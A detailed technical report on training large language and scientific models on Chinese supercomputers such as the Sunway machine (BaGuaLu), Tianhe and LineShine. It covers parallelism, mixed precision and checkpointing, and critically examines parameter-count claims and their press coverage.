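DeepSeek's cluster gave each processor much more work than the Sunway machine did. Judging by its speed and step time, the cluster processed about 63 million tokens per step, or 31,000 per GPU. The same batch spread over 96,000 Sunway nodes would give each node about 650. This difference helps explain why DeepSeek changed its router to keep tokens on nearby servers, while BaGuaLu sends tokens between supernodes and keeps gradients local.

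In the team's test, the layout with identical experts in the same supernode reached 386 petaflops, and the opposite layout reached 235. The 64% gain was much less than the factor of four in the formula because a training step also includes arithmetic, which takes the same time in both layouts. If the traffic ratio in the test was also 16, and the nodes did not communicate and calculate at the same time, the two speeds imply that communication took about 21% of each step in the faster layout and 52% in the slower one. The faster layout required no extra hardware and no change to the model.

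### Sharing the optimizer's work and balancing the experts

Data parallelism wastes memory because every node with the same parameters also keeps the same optimizer state and calculates the same update. ParO, BaGuaLu's parallel optimizer, divides this state among the nodes. Each node receives the summed gradients for its own share of the parameters, updates that share and sends the new weights to the others.

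ParO requires hardly any extra communication. It updates the weights halfway through an all-reduce like swCaffe's, when each node holds the finished sum for its part of the gradients. The second half of the all-reduce then distributes the new weights instead of the gradients.

Sharing optimizer data across nodes can make a model fit in memory when it otherwise wouldn't. The master copy and Adam's two averages take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter. If 16 nodes share those 12 bytes, each node needs 4 + 12/16 = 4.75 bytes per parameter. A node that holds ten billion parameters then needs 47.5 GB instead of 160 GB, which leaves about half of its 96 GB for activations and other data.

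The problem also arises on other machines. In an MoE model, each expert has fewer copies than the layers that all nodes share, so a divided optimizer has to handle the two differently. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimizer that accounts for expert parallelism on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel GPUs. Together with new GPU code for the experts, this optimizer made training up to 1.71 times as fast.

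SWIPE, another part of BaGuaLu, balances the number of tokens among experts. Suppose the router distributes 16 tokens among four experts, and its first choices give A eight, B four, C three and D one. The other three have to wait for A to finish. SWIPE limits each expert to four tokens and moves A's surplus to experts with room, one token to C and three to D, so the layer takes half as long.

Many MoE systems instead add a penalty to the loss when the router favours some experts, but this only encourages balance. Others limit how many tokens each expert can take and let the surplus skip the layer. SWIPE guarantees an even load and still sends every token to an expert, but some tokens go to experts that the router ranked lower. If this happens often, it may interfere with the specialisation that makes experts useful.

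An even load matters more as the number of nodes grows, because all of them wait for the busiest one. Even a router that assigned tokens uniformly at random would produce some imbalance. If 96,000 nodes each held one expert and received 650 tokens on average, the busiest node would receive about 110 more than the average, and the others would wait while it did 17% more work. A trained router that favours some experts can produce much larger differences.

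### Choosing a number format for each layer

The 16-bit formats offer the largest gain in speed on this chip, but FP16 can only represent positive values from about 6 × 10^-8 to 65,504. Many gradients are smaller than that and become zero. NVIDIA's standard recipes for mixed precision keep an FP32 master copy of the weights and multiply the loss by a large factor, such as 1,024, before the backward pass. This multiplies all gradients by the same factor, which the optimizer later removes. If a gradient becomes too large for FP16, the software skips the update and reduces the factor.

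Ma and colleagues found that these recipes failed for BaGuaLu. A single factor works poorly when gradients differ greatly between layers. If the largest gradient in one layer is 1,000, the factor cannot exceed 65. If important gradients in another layer are around 10^-10, the factor must be at least 600, so no value works for both layers.

The size of the machine adds to the difficulty, since an overflow on one node makes all nodes skip the update. If each of the 96,000 nodes had a one in 96,000 chance of overflowing in a given step, the machine would skip 63% of its updates.

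BaGuaLu therefore chooses the precision layer by layer. Large matrix products, which gain the most speed from 16-bit arithmetic, can use it, while calculations that are sensitive to range or rounding, such as long sums, exponentials and the loss, can stay in FP32. The choice also depends on the time spent converting between formats. Turning an FP32 number into a 16-bit one moves six bytes and does no useful arithmetic, so on a chip with slow memory it makes sense to keep neighbouring operations in the same format.

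He and colleagues describe a different approach from the machine's builders. Their software monitors the numerical error and scales the data up or down to keep most of it within FP16's range. A filter then discards results that overflow. They report that fewer than 2% overflow and that discarding them has little effect on the final result. This avoids discarding a whole step because of a few bad values, but it relies on those values being unimportant.

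Mixed precision made BaGuaLu 92% faster than FP32. By the team's figures, the chip's 16-bit peak is 3.9 times its FP32 peak, so training gained only part of the possible speedup. If memory or the network limited the speed, one would expect about a twofold gain, because a 16-bit number takes up half as many bytes as an FP32 number. The result would also fit the higher FP32 peak that Lockwood lists, 27.6 teraflops, which is half the 16-bit peak.

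### Reading data and saving checkpoints

When a training program starts on tens of thousands of nodes, they all load the same software libraries and then start reading training data. He and colleagues report that the Sunway machine's general file system handled this poorly. Each request had to pass through a forwarding node to a shared set of disks. They added a read-only file system that makes part of a forwarding node's solid-state drive appear as a local disk on the compute nodes. Loading AI libraries and data sets became about 100 times as fast. The system is simple because no node can change a file that another node is using.

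Training also has to write large checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model and optimizer state from which training can resume after a failure. If each of 96,000 nodes failed only once in ten years on average, some node would fail about every 55 minutes. For the 14.5-trillion-parameter model, the FP32 master weights and Adam's averages alone take up 1.8 GB per node when divided equally among all nodes. Each node then holds a different part of the state, so every node has to take part in saving it.

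The storage system described by He and colleagues includes a fast layer of solid-state drives for such bursts of writing. This layer keeps no redundant copies, to maximize speed and capacity. A checkpoint stored only there could be lost if a drive failed, so a careful user would move it to the slower general file system with a tool the builders provide.

The BaGuaLu paper is inconsistent about how the model is laid out. Its passage on saving checkpoints assumes that experts are divided within a supernode and that copies of the same expert are in different supernodes, which is the opposite of the layout that reached 386 petaflops. A supernode that held a complete model could save all the weights by itself, but when identical experts are grouped within a supernode, the weights are spread over many supernodes and each has to save its own part.

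The layout described in the checkpoint passage would not work without changes for the 14.5-trillion-parameter model. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 29 terabytes, but the 256 nodes of a supernode have 24.6 terabytes of memory in total.

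## What BaGuaLu measured and what 174 trillion parameters meant

The BaGuaLu team measured the speed of models with 1.93 trillion, 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion parameters on 96,000 nodes of the new Sunway machine. Each node has a 16-bit peak of 55.3 teraflops, for a combined peak of 5.3 exaflops.

| Parameters | Parameters ÷ nodes | Sustained speed | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 20 million | 1.180 exaflops | 22% |
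| 14.5 trillion | 151 million | 1.002 exaflops | 19% |
| 174 trillion | 1.8 billion | 0.230 exaflops | 4% |

About a fifth of peak is a good result for a machine built for simulation. It is about half the 38.9% that DeepSeek reached on its GPUs, but the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing.

### Operations performed and operations needed

The BaGuaLu team measured its speeds with hardware counters, which are circuits in the processor that count the floating-point operations it performs. DeepSeek's figure is an MFU, which excludes any operations beyond those the model's calculations require.

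Recomputation is often the largest source of extra operations. To save memory, many training programs discard activations after the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, so only 6 of every 8 operations count towards MFU. If BaGuaLu recomputed everything, its 22% would correspond to an MFU of about 17%.

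In *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the same Tsinghua group measured the effect of recomputation while training a 423-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. MFU was 30.0% when the program recomputed only selected operations and 24.6% when it recomputed whole layers. A hardware counter would have shown roughly 33% in the second case, because it also counts the repeated work.

MoE models can also waste arithmetic on padding. In *M6-T*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave each expert room for 25% more tokens than the average and filled unused slots with dummy tokens. At least a fifth of the experts' arithmetic therefore did nothing useful, though a hardware counter would include it. BaGuaLu probably needed little padding, since SWIPE gives every expert the same number of tokens. BaGuaLu's percentages are still best read as upper limits on MFU.

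The group's later system shows roughly what GPUs with a similar combined peak can achieve. Zhai and colleagues used 12,288 GPUs from an unnamed vendor, with a combined BF16 peak of 5.9 exaflops, and sustained 2.0 exaflops at a reported MFU of 35%.

### Where the 174 trillion comes from

In the largest BaGuaLu model, each expert consists of two matrices. The first turns the 4,096 numbers that represent a token into 73,728 numbers, and the second turns these back into 4,096. An expert therefore has 2 × 4,096 × 73,728 weights, or 604 million. The model has three layers with 96,000 experts each, one for every node:

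3 × 96,000 × 2 × 4,096 × 73,728 ≈ 173.9 trillion.

The total is high because the experts are very wide and the machine has many nodes. Three layers is very few for a language model. The models Zhai and colleagues trained have 32.

If the router sends each token to one expert per layer, the token passes through three experts with 1.8 billion weights in total. Attention in the three layers adds about 0.2 billion, assuming the usual four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. The model therefore has about 2 billion active parameters, or one in 86,000. GPT-3, OpenAI's dense model from 2020, uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, so it needs almost 90 times as much arithmetic.

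Zhai and colleagues list total and active parameters for several recent MoE models, which use a much larger share of their parameters:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 billion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Largest BaGuaLu-2 model | 1,041 billion | 35 billion | 3.4% |
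| Largest BaGuaLu model | 174,000 billion | about 2 billion | 0.001% |

Between the two BaGuaLu systems, the group reduced the total number of parameters by a factor of 167 but increased the number active for each token about 17-fold, so the newer model needs far more arithmetic per token.

Training a model with trillions of parameters did not require a supercomputer either. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a 10-trillion-parameter model that Alibaba trained on 512 NVIDIA V100 GPUs in about ten days. The team kept part of the model in the servers' ordinary memory and moved it to the GPUs as needed. Each step took about 180 seconds this way, so they first trained a version in which all 48 layers shared the same weights, which took 14 seconds per step. They then gave each layer its own copy of those weights and continued training. Most of the run's 15,000 steps were in the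 first stage, when the model had a small fraction of its final parameters.

### Why the largest model was slow

In the 174-trillion-parameter model, no two nodes hold the same expert, so ParO has no data-parallel group among which to divide the optimizer's work. Each node must update all 1.8 billion of its expert weights itself, 12 times as many as a node updates in the 14.5-trillion-parameter model if ParO divides that model's weights evenly.

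Updating a weight takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. With the number formats in the first section's table, Adam reads and writes 14 bytes each for every weight. For 1.8 billion weights that is about 51 GB, which takes 0.21 seconds at the 240 GB per second that BaGuaLu reached. In the same time, a node running at its peak could do all the arithmetic for about 1,000 tokens. ParO could not have reduced this time even if it had been available, because it removes duplicated work and this model has no duplicates.

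The optimizer alone could slow training to 4% of peak only if each node processed very few tokens per step, so communication probably contributed too. The experts in each layer are spread over all 375 supernodes, and a randomly chosen expert has a 0.3% chance of being in the same supernode as the token that needs it, so almost every token has to cross the slower links between supernodes. The messages are also short, and networks handle many short messages less efficiently than a few long ones. If a node sends out 1,000 tokens, they go to almost 1,000 different nodes, and each token takes up only 8 kilobytes in a 16-bit format.

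### What the team trained

A speed test needs only a few steps, because each step involves about the same amount of work. To show that a model could also learn, the team trained the 1.93-trillion-parameter model for 500 steps on half of the machine, and the loss fell to 3.46. They attributed the run's limited scale to "budgetary concerns".

The training data came from M6-Corpus, a Chinese collection that Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) describe in *M6*. BaGuaLu used the part that pairs images with text from encyclopaedias, web pages and online shops. That part contains 60.5 million images and 17.5 billion tokens.

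The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 3.46 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens, since e^3.46 ≈ 32. With the 21,128-token vocabulary that Yang and colleagues used for the same corpus, random guessing would give a loss of about 10, so the model had clearly learned something.

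The BaGuaLu team also wrote that the loss was near convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement, and cited the M6 work in support. The results from Alibaba's own models do not support this:

| Model | Parameters | Training steps | Loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaGuaLu | 1.93 trillion | 500 | 3.46 | 32 |
| M6-T, basic version | 1.4 billion | 500,000 | 2.645 | 14 |
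| M6-100B | 100 billion | not given | 2.297 | 10 |
| M6-10B | 10 billion | not given | 2.253 | 10 |

The comparison is not exact, because the two M6 models trained on several tasks and M6-10B trained on plain text before it trained on images. M6-T is the closest match, because it used the same corpus and also predicted the next word. Its loss was much lower than BaGuaLu's even though it had less than a thousandth as many parameters. Yang and colleagues also found that, for similar amounts of arithmetic, MoE models with more parameters reached a lower loss. A fully trained model of BaGuaLu's size should therefore have done better than M6-T on this corpus.

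The number of steps exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a step on 48,000 nodes can cover far more text than a step on the eight GPUs that trained the basic M6-T model. If every Sunway node processed just one example per step, 500 steps would cover 24 million examples, compared with 32 million for M6-T. But the optimizer changed BaGuaLu's weights only 500 times. Yang and colleagues used their first 500 steps to raise the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to its normal level. BaGuaLu's loss of 3.46 is plausible for a model early in training.

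The run was also too short to show whether SWIPE's equal distribution of tokens affects what the experts learn. Yang and colleagues tested a milder method, a penalty for uneven loads, and got a slightly worse loss after 500,000 steps (2.694 instead of 2.645).

The BaGuaLu paper shows no loss curve for the two larger models and reports no test of any model on a practical task such as describing images. There is therefore no published evidence that the 174-trillion-parameter model learned anything.

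The dataset would also have been far too small for the 174-trillion-parameter model. In one pass through the 17.5 billion tokens, each of the 96,000 experts in a layer would receive about 182,000 tokens on average, or one for every 3,300 of its weights. With 2 billion active parameters, and at the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that pass would need only 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP. At 230 petaflops, it would take about 15 minutes if all the counted operations were useful. DeepSeek-V3's training took roughly 16,000 times as much arithmetic.

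The team's defence is that BaGuaLu is a training system and that the paper was meant to show what the system could run. This is reasonable for a paper at a conference on parallel programming. The measurements show that a model of this size fits on the machine and that its training steps run. The 500-step run shows that the smallest model's loss falls under mixed precision. Ma and colleagues are also fairly careful in the abstract, where they write that BaGuaLu "can train" models with 14.5 trillion parameters and "has the capability to train" models with 174 trillion. They add that the second number rivals the number of synapses in a human brain, and the press concentrated on that comparison.

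### The "brain-scale" model in the press

BaGuaLu attracted wide attention only in June 2022, after the South China Morning Post published *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model*. The newspaper wrote that Chinese scientists had run a model "as sophisticated as a human brain" and had trained it with 174 trillion parameters. The Independent's *China achieves ‘brain-scale’ AI with latest supercomputer* (Cuthbertson, 2022) described an architecture as complex as the brain and confused the new machine with TaihuLight. The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence* reported more accurately that the team had trained a 1.93-trillion-parameter model and shown that the system could handle larger ones.

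"Brain-scale" referred only to size. According to The Decoder, the researchers used the term for any model with more than 100 trillion parameters. Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other, vary widely. TweakTown noted that some go as high as 1,000 trillion, almost six times BaGuaLu's parameter count. Even an exact match would not indicate ability, because a network has all of its parameters before training, when their values are still random.

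Reports also misunderstood the machine's speed. Asia Financial, citing the South China Morning Post, gave it as 5.3 exaflops without stating the number format, and some other reports called this single precision, or FP32. The 5.3 exaflops figure is the theoretical 16-bit peak. The FP32 peak of the same nodes is 1.3 or 2.6 exaflops, depending on which of two published figures for the chip is right. No BaGuaLu model sustained more than 1.18 exaflops in mixed precision.

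The 4.4 exaflops given in earlier reports was the sustained speed of a quantum-circuit simulation in mixed precision, so it does not contradict a higher theoretical peak. *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*, an article in Tom's Hardware, cited the difference between the two numbers as a sign that the machine's figures were unreliable.

TweakTown also wrote that the nodes could exchange data at more than 23 petabytes per second, which is almost certainly a misreading. The BaGuaLu team measured 240.2 gigabytes per second for a node loading data from its own memory, which doesn't require data to travel between nodes. Across 96,000 nodes, that rate adds up to 23.06 petabytes per second.

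Some surveys of the field also list the BaGuaLu system as a model. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) includes it among recently released models, with 174 trillion parameters and a date of April 2021, a year before the conference talk. *Trends in China's LLMs*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists it as a 14.5-trillion-parameter model released by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. GovAI used parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance, reasoning that models usually improve predictably with scale. That relationship depends on training larger models on enough data, but the BaGuaLu team trained the 14.5-trillion-parameter model only long enough to measure its speed.

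## Other models trained on Sunway and Tianhe machines

Chinese institutions have linked three other language models to Sunway or Tianhe machines: WuDao 2.0, GLM-130B and Tianhe Tianyuan. None is a publicly released general-purpose model that can be shown to have been trained on these machines. Scientists have had more success on the new Sunway machine with small networks for physics problems, but this work needs a very different kind of computation.

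### WuDao 2.0

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of the institutions behind BaGuaLu, launched WuDao 2.0 on 1 June 2021. WuDao 2.0 is a family of text and image models, the largest of which has 1.75 trillion parameters. Launch coverage was vague about the hardware. Du (2021) wrote in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* that the researchers had made quick progress partly because they could use China's supercomputing clusters. BAAI's open-source software for MoE models, FastMoE, let them train on both supercomputers and ordinary GPUs. Hua (2021) also credited FastMoE in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, a report for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, but did not mention a supercomputer.

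Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, gave the clearest statement in a podcast interview transcribed in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022). When the host asked whether the team used the Sunway supercomputer for training, Tang said yes but did not specify which Sunway machine. He added that the smaller models, with about 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, ran on normal hardware.

The structure of the largest model makes this plausible. According to *GLM-130B*, a project page by Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group, the team started from a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters and extended it with 480 experts. If each token goes to one expert, only about 4.8 billion parameters are active, or one in 365. Like BaGuaLu's models, the model therefore suits a machine with plenty of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state takes up 28 terabytes, which would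 fill 700 GPUs with 40 GB each but only about 290 nodes of the new Sunway machine.

It is harder to tell how well the team trained the model. Neither the interview nor the two launch reports give the number of nodes, the length of the run or the final loss. Tang said the team had not compared WuDao with GPT-3 because it could not get access to OpenAI's model. BAAI had published more than 20 smaller models based on WuDao but did not offer the largest one online because hosting it was too expensive, so partner companies copied it onto hard disks. Some of the code also remained private because it ran only on the supercomputer.

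Tang also mentioned a model with 100 trillion parameters, which the team had run in June 2021 without training it to convergence. "We just proved that we have the ability to do that," he said. The run was probably an early BaGuaLu run, given the model's size and BAAI's part in both projects.

WuDao 2.0 is the strongest candidate for a large language model that was trained on a Sunway machine and then put to use. The only evidence is a short answer from the project's leader, and outside researchers could not download the model to test it.

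### GLM-130B

GLM-130B is a dense model for Chinese and English from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu. It is finished and its weights are public, but its developers trained it on NVIDIA GPUs. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *GLM-130B* that they trained it on 400 billion tokens between 6 May and 3 July 2022, using 96 servers with eight A100 GPUs each. It scored 44.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above GPT-3.

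GLM-130B's link with Sunway comes from test runs made before the model was trained. Tsinghua KEG writes that the team still lacked computing power in March 2022 and got the chance to do test runs on four platforms: NVIDIA GPUs, Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerators, accelerators from the Chinese company Hygon, and a Sunway machine. The basic operators differed between platforms, so the team had to adapt its training code. Some operators were slow on long vectors, and the number format in the attention layers affected whether training converged. The code eventually ran on all four platforms, which the team called "a surprising achievement". In late April, Zhipu offered its A100 servers, and the actual training started there ten days later. The project page still lists Sunway as a supported platform, which may be why some readers think GLM-130B was trained on a Sunway machine.

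The new Sunway machine was large enough for the job. The A100 cluster ran at about 104 petaflops, including recomputation, which was 43.3% of its 16-bit peak of 240 petaflops. A Sunway node would run at 11 teraflops if it reached a fifth of its peak, as BaGuaLu's nodes did. About 9,400 nodes, a tenth of the number BaGuaLu used, could have matched the cluster if a dense model ran as efficiently as BaGuaLu's MoE models.

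The GLM-130B team also included some of the most experienced Sunway programmers in AI. Zixuan Ma and Jiaao He, the first two names on the BaGuaLu paper, helped to fix the model's training software. The team still trained its main model on NVIDIA A100s when it had the chance. Tsinghua KEG describes Zhipu's offer as generous but does not otherwise explain the choice.

The GLM-130B run also shows that a short demonstration can miss problems that appear later in training. It took more than 46,000 steps, while BaGuaLu's longest reported run took 500. More than 30 earlier trial runs at GLM-130B's scale had failed. Zeng and colleagues found that the loss sometimes spiked, and that the spikes became more frequent as training went on. One cause was that attention scores grew beyond the largest number FP16 can hold. Another was unusually large gradients in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into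 lists of numbers. The team kept sensitive parts of the attention calculation in FP32 and reduced the embedding gradients to a tenth of their size, which removed most of the spikes.

After getting its code to run on a Sunway machine, a team training a dense model in FP16 would still have to solve the same problems, as well as any caused by the machine itself.

### Language models from the Tianhe centres

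In May 2023 the national centre in Tianjin launched a language model called Tianhe Tianyuan. *China unveils supercomputer-powered rival to ChatGPT* (Ma, Liu and Yang, 2023) describes it as trained on Chinese data and "powered by domestic supercomputing and intelligent computing platforms". In Chinese usage, "intelligent computing" normally means data centres with AI accelerator cards, so it is unclear from this description how much of the training, if any, ran on the processors of a Tianhe supercomputer.

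The model appears to have no public version and no technical account that gives its size, training data and speed. The centre probably did build a language model, since many Chinese institutions did so in 2023, but the announcement is weak evidence about what Tianhe machines can train.

The centre in Guangzhou unveiled a new machine, Tianhe Xingyi, in December 2023. According to China Daily's *New-generation supercomputer unveiled* (2023), the centre expected it to meet demand for training large AI models as well as for simulation and data analysis. No released general-purpose model can be traced to Tianhe Xingyi.

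### Neural networks for quantum physics

Research teams have published much more about the scientific networks they trained on the new Sunway machine. Most of these networks describe quantum systems, which are hard to simulate because the number of configurations grows exponentially with the number of particles. If each particle's spin can point up or down, four particles have 16 configurations, and the 576 particles of a 24-by-24 lattice have 2^576, or about 10^173. To describe the system's state, physicists need a number for each configuration. A neural-network quantum state is a network that computes this number from the configuration, so physicists don't have to store all the numbers. Training adjusts the network until it describes the state with the lowest energy.

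In *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such a network for the 24-by-24 lattice. In *2^1296 Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to a 36-by-36 lattice and to a model of moving electrons. Researchers later applied the idea to molecules, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's supercomputer breakthrough uses 37 million processor cores*.

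| System | Possible configurations | Network parameters | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-by-24 spin lattice | 10^173 | 106,529 | over 30 million |
| 36-by-36 spin lattice | 10^390 | 421,953 | up to 40 million |
| 12-by-12 lattice of electrons | 10^69 | 113,815 | up to 40 million |
| Molecule with 120 spin orbitals | at most 10^36 | not reported | 37 million |

These networks are tiny compared with language models. The largest takes up only 3.4 megabytes in FP64, and the machine had almost a hundred cores for each of that network's parameters.

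The cores were busy because the method generates its own training data. Each process starts with one configuration, changes a few spins at random and uses the network's output to decide whether to keep the change. It also calculates the energy of each configuration it samples, which requires the network's output for many similar configurations. On the 36-by-36 lattice, this takes about 4 × 36², or 5,184, forward passes for every backward pass. Liang and colleagues write that one training step needs billions of forward passes, which account for over 95% of the running time. Training a language model takes one forward pass for each backward pass, or two with full recomputation.

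All of this work trains the network, but most of it resembles a traditional simulation based on random sampling. The processes can collect samples independently and exchange results only when they update the network. Training a large MoE model requires frequent all-to-all exchanges, which put far more strain on the links between nodes.

The number format also suits a scientific machine. Liang and colleagues consider 64-bit floating point (FP64) mandatory because the energy must be extremely accurate, so an AI chip's fast 16-bit circuits would be little help.

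The physicists also use a different optimizer. Adam can get stuck in a low-energy state that isn't the lowest, so they use stochastic reconfiguration, which takes into account how each pair of parameters varies together. For 421,953 parameters, this requires a matrix with 178 billion entries, or 1.4 terabytes in FP64. The program then solves a large system of linear equations, much like the one in the HPL benchmark. This approach is impossible for a language model, because with just one billion parameters the matrix would take up eight exabytes, several hundred times the combined memory of the 96,000 nodes that BaGuaLu used.

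The teams mainly report speed as scaling efficiency. Liang and colleagues achieved 94% in a weak scaling test, in which the work grows with the number of cores, and 72% in a strong scaling test, in which the total work stays the same. For the molecular calculation, Tom's Hardware reports 98% and 92%. These percentages compare a large run with a smaller one on the same machine, so a program can scale almost perfectly while using a small part of each chip's peak performance. Liang and colleagues note that networks for physics are often too small to keep the hardware busy. They reduced this problem by processing many configurations in one batch.

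The team also saved work by training on small lattices first. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so a network trained on a 6-by-6 lattice also works on a 10-by-10 one. They used each trained network as the starting point for the next larger lattice, up to 36 by 36.

### A weather model with AI components

*An AI-Enhanced 1km-Resolution Seamless Global Weather and Climate Model* describes a model that Duan, Zhang and colleagues ran on 34 million cores. Training plays a smaller part in this model. It divides the globe into cells about one kilometre wide, small enough to represent individual storms. The Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, so each core handles about 15 columns of air.

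The team's advertised "year-scale" speed refers to how much weather the model simulates in a given time. In AI-enhanced models like this, a neural network usually replaces formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as turbulence. Researchers train the network beforehand, and the simulation then runs it repeatedly for every column. The use of 34 million cores therefore shows that the machine can run a trained network inside a huge simulation, which is useful for science but is little evidence that it can train a large model.

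### What it costs to port a model

Software is a major reason so few teams have trained language models on these machines. The BaGuaLu team wrote more than 60,000 lines of operator code by hand, but this did not solve the problem for later users. *SwFormer*, a project to speed up transformers (the usual design of language models) on the new Sunway machine, reports that most tuning of AI operators had been for single core groups. Large models need the mode in which all six core groups share their memory, and operators were still slow in that mode. The project divides each operator into small blocks, measures which block sizes run fastest and schedules the blocks across the core groups.

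Language models might eventually write this code. *CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on writing 20 kernels, which are short routines for calculations such as matrix products or optimizer updates. The researchers, some of them from the national centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen, ran the generated code on the older Sunway TaihuLight. They also had the models write the same 20 kernels for Huawei's Kunpeng processor, which has the widely used ARM instruction set. The table gives the share of single attempts that produced correct code and the share of kernels that a model got right within five attempts.

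| Model | Sunway, single attempts | Sunway, within five | Kunpeng, single attempts | Kunpeng, within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 22% | 35% | 14% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 15% | 49% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 0% | 21% | 50% |

Three other models from DeepSeek and Alibaba also solved none of the Sunway problems. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of open-source Sunway code for models to learn from. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved ten of the 20 problems almost every time and never solved the other ten, which fits missing knowledge better than chance.

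Nearly all the correct Sunway kernels ran faster than the reference code, but the reference was a basic, unoptimized version. The test therefore does not show whether a model could match the hand-tuned routines needed for training. Longer programs were also less likely to be correct, which is a bad sign for a project that requires tens of thousands of lines of code.

On the other hand, the test probably underestimates what AI can do for porting now. It covers only 20 problems and leaves out models from OpenAI and Google. The newest models in it date from spring 2026, and coding ability has improved quickly since then. The models also don't see the error messages when their code is compiled and run, whereas a programmer would let an AI agent read them and try again.

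Three scientific institutions and the supercomputer company Sugon developed Yisuanfangzhou, a Chinese software platform announced in June 2026. According to China Daily's *China unveils software platform to boost use of homegrown supercomputing chips* (2026), it includes 16 ready-made solvers for fields such as fluid dynamics and deep learning, and an AI agent that sets up engineering simulations from descriptions in ordinary language. Its translator, BoundX, converts existing programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for its GPUs, to run on Chinese chips. The developers say that a job that took an engineer about ten hours now takes 30 minutes, and that 71% of automatic conversions succeed.

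That could save a lot of work, but a training program needs all its operators, so engineers would still have to deal with the conversions that fail. The platform is also mainly for scientific software, and its developers have not announced any large model trained with it.

China Daily mentions only "domestic chips", not Sunway. Sugon's involvement suggests the platform is mainly for the accelerators in Sugon's machines, although the team plans to support more types of chip. Sunway would be hard to add because CUDA programs are written for GPUs with caches, not for Sunway's manually controlled local memory.

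## LineShine: training on a supercomputer without GPUs

LineShine takes less work to program than Sunway machines because its processors use the widely supported Arm instruction set, have ordinary caches and run PyTorch. Its 16-bit peak of 10.9 exaflops is about twice that of the nodes BaGuaLu used. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* that they trained a 6.3-billion-parameter model called D2AR on 40,960 of LineShine's processors, sustaining 1.54 exaflops, an MFU of 15.7%. The team includes Yutong Lu, LineShine's chief designer, and Haohuan Fu, who presented an early deep learning library for TaihuLight in 2016.

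### The machine and the LX2 processor

The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen started developing the hardware in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). The machine has 22,680 nodes, each with two LX2 processors, which the centre designed with Huawei, according to *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026). Each LX2 has 304 cores, so the machine has 13.8 million.

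The cores form eight clusters of 38. Each cluster has a 28.5 MB cache, 4 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 32 GB of ordinary DDR memory. The table compares the LX2 with the new Sunway machine's processor and with NVIDIA's A100 GPU from 2020.

| | LX2 | SW26010-Pro | A100 (40 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 peak | 60.3 teraflops | 14.0 teraflops | 19.5 teraflops |
| 16-bit peak | 241 teraflops | 55.3 teraflops | 312 teraflops |
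| High-bandwidth memory | 32 GB at 4,000 GB/s | none | 40 GB at 1,555 GB/s |
| Ordinary memory | 256 GB at about 1,000 GB/s | 96 GB at 307 GB/s | none of its own |
| 16-bit operations per byte needed to reach peak | 60 from HBM, 240 from DDR | 180 | 200 |

The LX2's memory bandwidth is much better matched to its arithmetic speed than in earlier Chinese supercomputer processors. By the earlier reasoning about matrix products, square 16-bit matrices need only about 180 rows and columns to keep its arithmetic units busy when the data comes from HBM, and about 720 when it comes from DDR. However, the whole machine has only about 1.5 petabytes of HBM, compared with 11.6 petabytes of DDR.

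LineShine sustained 2.198 exaflops on HPL, the TOP500 benchmark. That is 80% of its peak, compared with 64% for El Capitan. It also reached 22.0 petaflops on the memory-heavy HPCG benchmark, ahead of El Capitan's 17.4. The machine used about 42 megawatts.

LineShine reached 7.92 exaflops on HPL-MxP, which mostly uses 16-bit arithmetic. This is 3.6 times its HPL speed, whereas El Capitan gains a factor of 9.2. The smaller gain comes from the LX2's design rather than poor utilization, since LineShine reached 72% of its 16-bit peak. The chip's peak speed doubles from FP64 to FP32 and doubles again at 16 bits, while GPUs for AI devote much more of their circuitry to low-precision formats.

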